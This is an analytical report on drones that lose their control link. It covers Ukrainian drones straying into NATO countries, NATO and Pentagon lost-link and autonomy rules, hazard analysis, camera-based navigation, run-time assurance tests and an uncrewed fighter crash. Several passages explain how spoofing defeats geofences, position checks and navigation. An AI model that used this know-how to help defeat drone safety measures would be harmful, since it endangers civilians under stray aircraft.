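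A recording of the false signals would be the best test of whether the drones were redirected deliberately. If the signals gave the same position every night, whatever Ukraine was attacking, that would suggest routine protection. A false position that moved with each attack and always sent the drones towards a NATO country would be hard to explain as an accident. Receivers on the Estonian and Finnish coasts could pick up some of these signals, at least from high ground or aircraft. Neither government appears to have released such a recording, so deliberate redirection remains possible but unproven. Interference meant to protect Russian targets explains the drones near the ports just as well and requires fewer assumptions.

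### Russia's claim that the countries opened their airspace

In March Russian media reported that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian drones on their way to the Leningrad region. Military Times traced the claim to Mash, a popular Russian Telegram channel, from which state television picked it up. In May Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service said, without offering evidence, that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states and had already sent personnel to Latvia. It threatened Latvia with "just retribution".

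The governments concerned deny that the four countries let Ukraine use their airspace for strikes. Tykhyi said that they had never allowed it and that Ukraine had never asked them to. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, also denied giving permission, according to Fakti.bg's *Estonia Scrambles Allied Fighter Jets over Drones*.

The public evidence weighs against the Russian claim. If the drones had permission to be there, NATO jets would probably not have shot them down, and governments would probably not have publicly demanded that Ukraine move its routes. Radar also showed many of the drones entering from Russia or Belarus, which is inconsistent with launches from Latvia.

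A weaker version of the claim, that Ukraine uses NATO airspace as cover without asking, is harder to dismiss. Kyiv told Estonia that it does not, and Herem said that the wreckage did not prove otherwise. He mainly argued that thousands of drones had attacked targets near Estonia, and that far more than 39 would have flown through Estonian airspace if Ukraine had wanted to use it as a corridor. His argument is persuasive against regular use but does not rule out occasional use. Ukraine could settle the question by showing its allies the routes it loaded onto the drones, and may have done so privately.

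### How many drones strayed

According to Forsal.pl, Finland's forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week at the end of March. Five drones are known to have crashed in Finland and the Baltic states between 23 and 29 March. If both figures cover the same week, about one drone in 500 crashed there.

The estimate of 2,500 may be too high. It implies more than 350 drones a night, while the governor of the Leningrad region and Russian media usually report far fewer shot down. They reported 38 for the night of 1 September and just over 60 for a large attack in May. Herem said both sides' air defences were up to 80 per cent effective against petrol-engined drones. At that rate, 60 shot down would mean about 75 launched. If Ukraine launched 75 a night, it would have launched 525 in a week, and five crashes would be about 1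 per cent of that total. Russian figures leave out drones that came down elsewhere on the way, so the actual number launched may lie between the two estimates. For the longer period, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung refers to hundreds of long-range drones launched towards north-western Russia, and Herem to thousands.

Counts of the stray drones differ. UNIAN, citing The Times, reported in August that about a dozen drones might have gone off course because of electronic warfare since March. In late June, European Pravda's *Drones falling on NATO member states' territory is an acceptable price* (2026) had already reported dozens that had crashed or flown out again. The smaller number may cover only drones that officials attribute to interference.

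Even an exact share would understate how often the drones stray, because drones that cross a border to the west are reported, while those that veer east fall in Russian forests, where nobody outside Russia can tell them from drones that air defences shot down. If errors were equally likely in all directions and a quarter of them led into one of the four countries, the total number of stray drones would be four times the number those countries' governments could have seen.

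### What Ukraine changed

The neighbours mostly asked Ukraine to change its drones' routes. In early spring an Estonian colonel, Ants Kiviselg, said Estonia had advised Ukraine to choose other corridors. In May the Estonian defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, asked Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible. He later said the easiest remedy would be for Ukraine to control its own activities better, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Send Air Defense Experts to Baltic states* (2026). In late June, however, the Estonian foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called drones falling on NATO territory an acceptable price, and pointed out that up to 60 per cent of Russia's oil exports pass through the Gulf of Finland.

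Ukraine apologised, said it would continue its strikes, and offered to send experts. *Ukrainian Drone Veterans Head to Baltics* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported on 10 June that a team would go to Latvia the following week to assess its air defences. Such experts can help Latvia find and destroy stray drones, but they do not make Ukrainian drones less likely to stray. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that Kyiv was in "daily contact" with the Baltic states about preventive measures, but declined to describe them.

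Ukraine does not appear to have announced any change to its routes, or to have added a geofence or a self-destruct function to its drones. It has good reason not to announce new routes, because Russia could move its air defences to meet them. A geofence would not stop a drone over Estonia whose receiver placed it at a Russian airfield, but it might have stopped the drone that crossed three countries on 11 November, if that drone's position reading was correct. A timer that destroyed a drone well after its planned arrival would limit how much farther it could fly, but the wreckage would fall wherever the drone was.

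Drone crashes in Estonia may have become less frequent after early June. Five of the six known crashes had happened by then, and the sixth drone was found in August but may have fallen earlier. No other crashes there are known up to 2 December, although drones kept entering the country until 27 November. Better routes could explain this, but six crashes are too few to rule out luck.

Estonia and Finland expect drones to keep coming and have adapted. Estonia is buying more radars and acoustic sensors, which detect engine noise. Herem said that keeping Estonia's ground-based air defences permanently ready would take more than 1,000 people year-round, and that even then they could not fire towards Russia. Finland closes parts of the eastern Gulf of Finland to aircraft and ships when it expects an attack nearby. One closure, during a Ukrainian raid in November, lasted about three and a half hours.

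## What design rules require when the link is lost

No shared design rule required Russia or Ukraine to give their attack drones a geofence or a timer that ends the flight. The detailed rules on lost links apply to large drones that return to land and share the sky with airliners. NATO and the American authorities wrote most of these rules, which regulate the radio link more closely than the stored route the drone follows when the link is lost.

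### NATO's standard for large drones

NATO's *STANAG 4671* sets minimum design requirements for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly fly among other traffic. NATO adapted it from civil rules for light aircraft and added chapters on the data link and the control station. Compliance makes it easier to get permission to fly in other countries that have ratified the standard. NATO issued the first edition, *UAV Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)*, in September 2009. A standards catalogue lists the April 2019 version, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)*, as current.

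Under the first edition, the manufacturer must write a link-loss strategy, get it approved and print it in the flight manual. The aircraft must automatically try to regain the link, and a distinct sound and a visual signal must alert the crew when the link is lost. Under the accompanying guidance, the aircraft should store its emergency route on board, and the control station should predict and display the aircraft's position while it is out of contact.

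Other paragraphs are meant to prevent loss of the link. No single failure in the link's design may lead to a hazardous event. The station must continuously monitor both the command link and the return link, and must warn the crew before the aircraft flies out of range or turns so that its body blocks the antenna.

The definition of a catastrophic failure in NATO's glossary includes uncontrolled flight that could kill someone, and uncontrolled flight includes leaving the planned or contingency route. By that definition, the runaway Reaper of 2009 and the Fire Scout near Washington both suffered catastrophic failures, although neither hurt anyone.

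NATO's standard excludes deliberate interference with the link, navigation requirements, crew training, the release of weapons and any flight whose path the crew cannot predict. Its text is not quite consistent, because it requires designers to protect the link from electromagnetic interference, which the glossary defines to include intentional interference. But the introduction explicitly excludes deliberate interference, so the standard does not cover resistance to an enemy's jamming. The later text keeps this exclusion, according to the catalogue GlobalSpec. Australia's military regulator, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, lists link security among the omissions that can affect flight safety.

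### American rules for aircraft, crews and controllers

The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C) covers all crewed and uncrewed military aircraft, but it is only guidance and may not be cited as a requirement. The 2014 edition, catalogued under NPFC, is still the most recent. The U.S. Air Force amends it by notice; *MIL-HDBK-516C Change Notice 8* (2022), for instance, deleted the criterion on licensing radio frequencies.

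Each aircraft programme draws its own certification basis from the handbook. The U.S. Air Force's *AWB–004A*, a bulletin on the method, compares this to a high jump. The criterion is that the athlete must clear the bar, and someone must then set a measurable standard and choose a way to check it. For a lost link, the criterion might be that the aircraft stays safe without its crew. The standard, to use invented figures, might be that it starts its stored route within 30 seconds and keeps within 2 km of it. Engineers could check this by cutting the link at ten points in a test flight. If they instead cut it once, in good weather, with a route loaded that morning, the aircraft would pass the same criterion on much weaker evidence.

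Under Air Force procedures, crews handle the rest. They load the emergency mission, update it during the flight and sometimes have to cut the command link themselves. These rules work only if crews can tell whether they have followed them, and the crew of the Reaper that crashed in May 2017 could not easily tell.

The FAA has mostly dealt with lost links by approving a plan for each operation. When controllers see the transponder code 7400, they are supposed to look up that plan and clear the way for the drone. If the drone departs from the plan, they treat the flight as an emergency. This arrangement failed at Nogales, where the controllers did not know the plan.

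If all drones behaved the same way after losing their link, controllers would not need to look up each one's procedure. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project for the research organisation MITRE, found that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made drones less predictable for controllers. RTCA, an American standards body, has since published common procedures for civil drones, modelled on those for crewed aircraft that lose their radio. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, they become official only if the FAA formally adopts them. Military drones on combat missions would still need their own procedures, since a predictable route also helps an enemy.

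### Ending a flight on a test range

RCC 319, the American test ranges' common standard for flight termination systems, sets a reliability goal of 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Proving that by trial alone would take 2,995 successful terminations in a row, so engineers rely on duplicate parts and tests of each component.

Adding a second termination receiver can reduce either missed commands or accidental terminations, but it makes the other more frequent. Suppose each receiver misses one genuine command in 100 and activates without a command once in 100,000 flight hours. If either receiver can end the flight, the system will miss only one command in 10,000, but the aircraft will destroy itself by mistake twice as often as with one receiver. If both receivers must activate, accidental terminations almost disappear, but the system misses about one genuine command in 50.

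Neither arrangement would have saved the Global Hawk that crashed in 1999, because the command it received was valid.

### Possible responses to a lost link

None of these rules prescribes one response for every aircraft. Designers and crews can choose among six, and often combine them.

| Response | What must still work | Whom it endangers | When it is the worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and wait | Engine, flight controls, position | Other aircraft at that height; people below when the fuel runs out | Over enemy territory, or near a border without a reliable position |
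| Return to base | The same, with a correct route and enough fuel | People and aircraft along the route | The route crosses hostile airspace, or the home position is wrong |
| Land at a chosen point | The same, with an accurate height and automatic landing or a parachute | People at the landing site | The position is false, or an enemy can reach the site |
| Carry on with the mission | Everything the mission needs | Anyone who has moved into the target area | The aircraft is armed and its crew would have called off the attack |
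| Crash in a chosen place | Flight controls, position, and an engine or enough height to glide | People who have moved there since planners chose it | The maps are old or the position is false |
| Self-destruct | Power, a timer or receiver, and the destruct mechanism | People under the debris; ground crews who handle the charge | Over a town, or after a termination signal received by mistake |

The responses that give the most control over where the aircraft ends up also need the most working equipment. Returning to base, the usual choice, depends entirely on the stored route. One wrong position in that route could send the aircraft toward the wrong place, as when an Irish drone reportedly set off from Chad for Ireland. Self-destruction needs the least equipment, so it remains available when nearly everything else has failed.

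An unarmed drone taking photographs on a planned route can reasonably continue its mission after losing the link, because controllers already know the route and nobody gets hurt if the photographs are useless. Continuing is dangerous for an armed drone, because its crew can no longer call off the strike if a school bus stops beside the target.

### An armed drone near a border

The choice is harder when the aircraft's position estimate is unreliable. In a hypothetical case, a drone carrying two missiles is cruising at 300 km/h, 60 km south of a neutral country's border, when its command link fails. Its base is 150 km farther south, and the wind may be blowing at up to 50 km/h from any direction.

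| Situation | Position trustworthy | Position not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft, clear way home | Lock the weapons, fly the stored route and circle at the base | Lock the weapons, fly south by compass for 30 minutes, then circle |
| Enemy air defences on the way home | Fly a stored detour, or hold away from the border | Fly a compass heading that avoids them, even if it ends farther from the base |
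| Too little fuel to reach the base | Crash at a chosen empty site | Fly south until the fuel runs out |
| The link returns for a few seconds | Stay on the stored route until the crew can see flight data and deliberately takes over | Do the same, then let the crew steer by ground radar |
| The drone keeps flying towards the border | End the flight at a geofence short of the border | The crew ends the flight by a separate receiver, using ground radar |

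A drone that has lost its link and does not know its position should fly toward its base rather than circle. A circling drone drifts with the wind, and a 50 km/h wind from the south would carry it across the border in 72 minutes. If it flies south by compass and clock for half an hour, the wind can push it at most 25 km from its intended position, and a compass error of two degrees adds about 5 km. It therefore arrives within about 30 km of its base, where a crew can reach it by line-of-sight radio. Even if it then circles in a wind from the south, it needs more than three and a half hours to drift to the border.

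The drone must also determine which column it is in. If jamming blocks the satellite signals, the drone detects the loss, and an inertial system as good as an airliner's would keep it in the middle column for hours. A slow spoofing attack is worse, because the drone may keep navigating by a false position and fly its stored route to the wrong place. A cautious planner would therefore treat satellite positions near a heavily jammed border as suspect from the moment the link fails.

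A link that returns for only a few seconds should have its own row, because a brief or partial recovery apparently took both the Fire Scout and the Predator in the March 2016 incident out of their lost-link routines.

### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for what could go wrong, how badly and how often. NATO calls its version a functional hazard assessment, and designers normally do it before the first flight. The 2006 crash near Nogales is a useful example because the NTSB published enough detail to work through the steps in hindsight.

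1. **List the functions.** The drone needs thrust, a working console and a way to reach safety without its link.
2. **Ask how each can fail.** The pilot's console can freeze. If the crew switches to the other console without matching the levers, the engine stops.
3. **Follow the effects.** The crew cuts the command link to start the lost-link profile, which begins with a climb. Without an engine the aircraft sinks, and nothing on board will restart the engine.
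4. **Rate the severity.** The drone came down less than 100 yards from a house, so the failure could have killed someone and counts as catastrophic.
5. **Estimate the frequency.** The consoles had frozen nine times in three months. Even if the station had run day and night, that is one freeze in about 240 hours. NATO classes anything more common than once in 1,000 flight hours as frequent.
6. **Reduce the risk and repeat.** The analysts change the design and go through the steps again.

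The fifth step also has to include the crew. If one console switch in 100 went wrong unnoticed, the engine would stop about once in 24,000 hours. NATO calls an event "extremely remote" if it happens between once in 100,000 and once in a million flight hours, so this accident was much too likely to qualify.

For the sixth step, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks the remedies. Removing the hazard from the design comes first, then protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. The border agency had relied on a checklist, which is in the lowest-ranked group, while several of the NTSB's recommendations rank higher.

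Hazard analyses go wrong most easily when they multiply probabilities that are not independent. Multiplying one lost link in 1,000 hours by one failed profile in 200, as in the earlier example, gives one runaway in 200,000 hours. If an electrical fault disables both the link and the profile once in 50,000 hours, runaways are five times as common as calculated. A single fault that disabled several systems at once probably caused each of the Predator losses of April 2009 and June 2015.

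### Which past failures the rules would have caught

NATO's standard would probably have prevented the accidents that began with a badly configured control station. Under its guidance, designers should make sure that the settings are identical before and after control passes from one console to another. A station built that way would have kept the engine running at Nogales in 2006 and would not have set the throttle to idle on the Predator in March 2016. Both aircraft were older than the standard, however, and according to the standard, drones designed before its approval might not comply with it.

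The guidance would probably also have prevented the taxiing accident of December 1999. It requires planning software to check entries against the aircraft's limits, and no sensible limit would have allowed the Global Hawk to taxi at 155 knots. Another rule requires a voice recorder in the control station. A recorder would not have prevented the Nogales crash, but it would have settled the conflicting accounts of who decided to cut the link.

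NATO requires the link to be protected against lightning, at a level that the certifying authority accepts. The Reaper lost in May 2015 had no lightning protection, so an authority applying the rule would have had to notice the gap, but could have accepted it.

The rules would have been less help with the stale route that led to the Reaper crash of May 2017. The guidance calls for a display of the drone's expected position after it loses its link, based partly on the link-loss strategy the crew has entered. If the display had shown the route the pilot believed he had sent, it would have reinforced his mistake. To reveal the mistake, it would have had to show the route read back from the aircraft.

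The rule on storing the route has a similar weakness, because it requires the route to be on board but not to be correct, current or readable. The Predator lost in January 2016 had an emergency mission stored on board, but the mission was corrupted. A thorough hazard analysis should find such problems, but the link-loss paragraphs are written as if the stored route works.

NATO's design rules barely cover false positions, because NATO left navigation requirements and deliberate interference to other rules. The guidance does call for monitoring the difference between the aircraft's actual and commanded location, but a spoofed receiver reports the commanded location as the actual one. The Global Hawk that broke up in 2017 had a related problem, because a faulty navigation unit was supplying the data that a monitor would have checked.

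This standard covers fixed-wing aircraft, so it would not have applied to the Fire Scout. General rules also rarely catch flaws like the Fire Scout's. The sensible requirement to regain the link automatically creates a moment when a late command can interrupt the lost-link routine. To find the flaw, testers would have had to send commands deliberately as the timer expired.

### Weapons and lost communications

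The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, concerns what an armed drone may attack rather than where it flies. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. That version had a clause on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, meaning weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive's text required designers to ensure that, with "degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select new targets itself. It could still attack targets that an operator had already selected.

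The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the clause. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a weapon designed to select targets after losing its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous. Unless it fell under an exception, mainly for defensive uses, it would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

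However, the 2023 definition depends on what designers intend a weapon to do, while the 2012 clause covered what it would actually do. If a software flaw made a drone select a new target after its link failed, the design would have violated the 2012 clause. Under the 2023 text, the same event would count as a failure, and designers must reduce failures to an acceptable level. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this list came from the earlier version.

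The 2023 text also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or obtain further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost its link cannot obtain that input, so it must stop if it cannot meet those limits. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it would not apply to a runaway Global Hawk or an unarmed Fire Scout.

The directive is now under revision. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the annual review is meant to keep pace with advances in AI.

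Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with keeping weapons within a limited area and letting operators terminate their use, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

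The risk of losing communications is also the main military argument for more autonomy. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that such weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If an armed drone stops fighting whenever its link fails, an enemy has a good reason to jam it. But jamming often comes with spoofing, so a drone's position data is least reliable when it would have to choose targets alone. A new version of the directive that permits target selection after a lost link would need to address both problems.

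### One-way attack drones

Airworthiness rules are poorly suited to one-way attack drones. NATO's standard is mainly for aircraft that regularly fly among other traffic, and it does not cover the release of weapons. A one-way attack drone flies once, in a war, and is not supposed to land. Military safety rules for fuzes apply to many warheads, but they mainly protect the people who store and launch the weapon.

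DoDD 3000.09 is the closest thing American forces have to a rule on stray drones. It explicitly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and its definition of semi-autonomous weapons arguably covers a drone sent to coordinates chosen by an operator. If such a drone cannot finish its attack in the intended time and area, it must stop the attack. Without a link, it cannot consult an operator, so it would need its own geofence or timer, and spoofing can defeat the geofence.

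The Pentagon directive does not bind Russia or Ukraine, but the laws of war require both to aim at specific military targets and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The Chicago Convention of 1944 bars a state's military aircraft from entering another country's airspace without permission. These rules cover attacks and flights but do not specify how a drone must be designed.

A timer would be the easiest precaution to add. A drone flying 1,000 km at 150 km/h needs six hours and 40 minutes. If its operators allowed 40 minutes more for headwinds and it met none, it could fly 100 km past its target before the timer ended the flight. In March 2026, a drone may have overshot Ust-Luga in the direction of Kouvola. If it did, such a timer would have brought it down near the Finnish coast, about 60 km short of where it crashed.

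## Tests of on-board autonomy as a remedy

A timer limits how far a stray drone can fly, but does not put it back on course. A more ambitious remedy is an aircraft that can find its position without satellites, check its flight against safety limits and choose a sensible action when its operators cannot reach it. Engineers have flown drones that navigate by camera, and a fighter jet whose computer overrode its pilot near a boundary. There is much less public evidence on aircraft that decide what to do after losing their control link.

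### Navigating by camera and terrain

A drone can measure its speed over the ground by comparing successive camera images, but small errors add up, as they do in inertial navigation. To remove the accumulated error, it has to match the terrain below to a map. It can compare ground heights with a stored elevation map, a method that dates from cruise missiles of the 1970s, or compare its camera images with satellite photographs.

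Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested satellite-photograph matching and terrain matching on recorded flight data. They work for a Spanish autopilot maker, so they were assessing their own product. Over a 36 km flight, inertial navigation alone drifted by about 4 per cent of the distance flown, and tracking motion by camera drifted by about 1 per cent. At those rates, a drone on a 1,000 km flight would be about 40 km off course with inertial navigation alone and about 10 km off with camera tracking. Matching to satellite photographs kept the average error on the 36 km flight to 31 metres. Terrain matching gave an average error of 239 metres over 187 km.

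The same team flew a 10 kg drone at Jammertest 2025, an event in Norway where organisers jam and spoof satellite signals. The transmitters jammed the signals for five minutes and then broadcast a fixed false position. The drone's software detected the attack, stopped using satellites and followed its planned route to the end. But it navigated by comparing camera images with pictures from an earlier flight over the same area, when satellite navigation worked. An attack drone on its way to a Russian port has no such pictures. A fixed false position with almost no speed is also much easier to detect than a gradual drift away from the true position.

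An open contest in Germany was a harder test, because the teams did not choose the conditions. Drones had to fly a 9 km course below 25 metres without satellite navigation, and nobody could survey the area beforehand. Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) report in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* that only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres. Their own drone won. It used a laser scanner to find buildings and trees, then corrected its estimated position by matching them to a public height map. Its six competition flights covered 0.9 to 1.4 km each, with typical errors of 6 to 11 metres, compared with 8 to 53 metres when position was estimated from camera motion and compass alone. On two of the six flights, the correction made the estimate slightly worse. Some rivals tried using satellite photographs, which proved highly unreliable so close to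 the ground.

Image matching works better at higher altitudes. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) reports an average error of 5.88 metres over 55 km of flight at eight sites in Austin, Texas. The software company Palantir claims an error of about 7 metres over 2.7 km on a small American drone, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Red Cat tests Palantir’s Visual Navigation software on Black Widow drone*.

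### When a match is wrong

Averages like these can hide the most serious errors. The system in *NGPS* (2026) matched its images to satellite photographs 87 per cent of the time, but it failed on 21.7 per cent of frames at 150 metres, the greatest height tested. Failing to find a match is fairly harmless, because the drone can navigate by camera motion until the next one, but a match to the wrong place is worse, because the software uses it to correct the drone's position.

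Designers therefore add a check that can reject a match. In *Verification of Vision-Based Terrain-Referenced Navigation Using the Iterative Closest Point Algorithm*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) flew a Cessna at 3, 4 and 5 km over South Korea and compared elevation maps built from its camera images with a terrain database. Their software discards any position that differs from the expected one by more than three standard deviations. This catches most gross errors, but the expected position comes from the drone's own running estimate. If a slow spoofing attack has already shifted that estimate, and its calculated uncertainty is still small, the check will reject correct matches.

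Researchers are still working out how far to trust each match. Yin, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* that two systems with the same average error can have very different effects. Errors that scatter in all directions cancel out over repeated matches, but if every match is 30 metres too far east, the error persists. Their method of estimating the reliability of each match reduced the error of simulated corrections by 5 to 8 per cent, but they have not yet tested it in navigation. *SASGeo* (2026) proposes a rule for withholding doubtful positions, but its test used synthetic maps and no aircraft.

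These methods would address interference with satellite navigation, the most common suspected cause of the Baltic incidents, but they would work less well on that route than in Austin. Train García and colleagues note that terrain matching needs hills and that image matching struggles over uniform surfaces such as the sea. The drones crossed flat country to reach ports on the Gulf of Finland. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center add that small attack drones have little room for sensors.

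Better navigation cannot correct a wrong destination. If somebody confused Yarun with Jarun when programming the Tu-141 that crashed in Zagreb, navigating by camera would have brought it closer to the students' residence.

### Run-time assurance

A program that flies an aircraft through unforeseen situations is usually too complicated to test in every case. Run-time assurance leaves such a program in control most of the time and uses a much simpler one to enforce the safety limits. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to work by the computer scientist Lui Sha in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that engineers can hope to verify the simple program because it does not have to perform the mission, only keep the system safe or bring it back to safety.

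The best public flight test took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed their system on the X-62, a modified F-16. It worked like this:

1. **Complex controller.** A person or program sends a command, such as a steep turn towards a geofence. In these tests it was a human pilot.
2. **Monitor.** Software repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began its fall-back manoeuvre now. It finds the smallest margin, *h*, that would remain between the aircraft and any limit.
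3. **Switch.** If *h* is large, the pilot's command passes unchanged. As *h* shrinks, the system mixes in more of the fall-back: command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fall-back, where λ = e^(−β*h*) and β sets how sharply the system intervenes.
4. **Safe fall-back.** At the limit, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies only the fall-back, a level 180-degree turn.
5. **Return.** When the pilot steers away from the limit, λ falls and control goes back to the pilot.

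If engineers choose β so that λ, the fall-back's share of the command, halves with every five seconds of margin, the fall-back supplies 6 per cent of the command at 20 seconds, half at five seconds and all of it at zero. Older designs instead switch abruptly from one controller to the other.

The pilot tried to break the limits. He pushed against a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 metres), and in another test he rolled towards the geofence for about 25 seconds while the system held the jet parallel to it. The aircraft stayed within its height limits and behind the geofence in all 14 tests, flown on five flights. It briefly exceeded its g-force limit by a fraction of a g, and it bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit.

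The 14 tests are good evidence that the method works on a full-sized jet, but not that it almost always works. If the tests were independent, a system that failed 19 per cent of the time would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The method's guarantees also rest on a simplified model that treats the jet as a point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues write that the system can supervise an AI pilot too, but no AI pilot flew in these tests.

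Automatic ground-collision avoidance is the oldest version of this remedy in regular service. It compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots, many of whom had passed out or become disoriented. This record is much stronger evidence than any test programme, but it comes from aircraft with a working engine and flight computer, and a Predator that has lost its engine cannot pull up for long.

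### What a geofence needs

A monitor that turns a drone back at a boundary must act early enough to leave room for the turn. A drone flying at 300 km/h and banking 30 degrees turns with a radius of 1.2 km, so it must start turning at least that far from the boundary. The monitor must also allow for errors in the drone's position. After three hours on an inertial system as good as an airliner's, the error could be 11 km, so a fence meant to protect a border would have to lie about 12 km inside it. Navigation by camera would let planners move the fence much closer to the border.

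The monitor also has to run on equipment that survives the original fault. In several of the earlier cases, that would have required equipment separate from the main flight computer, with its own power.

| Earlier case | Navigation without satellites | Monitor with a geofence |
|---|---|---|
| Predator B, Nogales, 2006 | No help | No help; the engine had stopped |
| Reaper, Afghanistan, 2009 | No sign that position was the problem | Could have turned it back, if the flight controls still obeyed |
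| Fire Scout, Maryland, 2010 | No help | Probably would have kept it away from Washington |
| Reaper, May 2017 | No help; it knew its position | No help; its old route lay in permitted airspace |
| Global Hawk, June 2017 | A further source to compare with the faulty unit | Little help, if it used the same false data |
| Ukrainian drones, 2026 | Would probably have kept many on course | Works only with a correct position |

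The Reaper in the May 2017 incident needed a different check, one that compared its remaining fuel with the length of its stored route. A program doing this would have found that the aircraft could not complete the route, and could have skipped the old waypoints. This is a kind of decision, but it requires only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take general instructions from the fighters' pilots. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Of the service's aircraft, they come closest to being able to operate without a link.

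At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. General Atomics paused test flights the same day, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused* quotes a spokesman as saying that established procedures and safeguards had worked. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

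After a joint review with the Air Force, the company reported in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) that the crash happened because the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot uses these figures to decide how far to move the control surfaces. If it places the centre of gravity too far forward, for example, it moves them too far and the nose rises more sharply than it should. Just after take-off, there is little height to recover. The statement does not give the size or direction of the error. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026). Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash (Defense One, 2026).

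The stated fault in the YFQ-42A crash was in the autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flying, while separate mission software, the "AI pilot", tells it which manoeuvres to make. Some coverage nevertheless blamed artificial intelligence. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a database entry labelled "AI generated", describes the crash as a malfunction of the AI system.

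The crash is therefore no evidence that the AI pilot makes bad decisions. It does show a limit of on-board autonomy, which depends on an autopilot to carry out every decision. Run-time assurance has the same limit. On the X-62, it sent its safe commands through the jet's existing flight controls, so it could not have corrected a fault in them.

Testing has since moved quickly. By September the aircraft was flying with crewed Air Force fighters (Trevithick 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). On 1 December, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis 2026) reported that the aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert.

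Neither the Air Force nor the manufacturers appear to have published what these aircraft do when they lose their link. Choosing that response is harder than for a Reaper. At 900 km/h, a drone that waits 30 seconds before reacting covers 7.5 km, and circling near an enemy's air defences would probably get it shot down. Its stored route would also have to avoid the crewed jets flying beside it.

### More ways to fail

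On-board autonomy adds parts that can fail. In the German contest, a faulty Wi-Fi card restarted the winning drone's main computer during one flight, and a software fault ended another. Three more flights ended because of a low battery. None of the six flights ended because the drone lost track of its position, so its navigation was more reliable than the rest of the drone.

Unlike a broken ignition cable on one Predator, a software flaw affects every aircraft running the same version, and the same conditions can trigger it in all of them. *GURU* reports that such shared faults have been the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants. The established defence is to use programs of different design, but this costs more, and cheap attack drones are unlikely to have it.

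A drone that needs no link is also harder to stop. The Fire Scout's crew recovered it by changing ground stations, and the Reaper's crew steered theirs into a mountainside in 2009. Both crews could act only because their aircraft began accepting commands again. The owners of an attack drone that navigates by camera and has no radio can't regain control this way, and a country it strays into can't divert it by jamming and can only shoot at it.

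### From runaway drones to autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the best-known case that such failures matter more when a weapon chooses its own targets. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that complex systems sometimes fail in ways that tests don't reveal, and that an enemy will look for those failures. A human operator can limit the harm by noticing the problem and stopping, but without one, a weapon can repeat its mistake, and many identical weapons can make it at the same time. He proposed judging a weapon by the damage it could do before people regained control.

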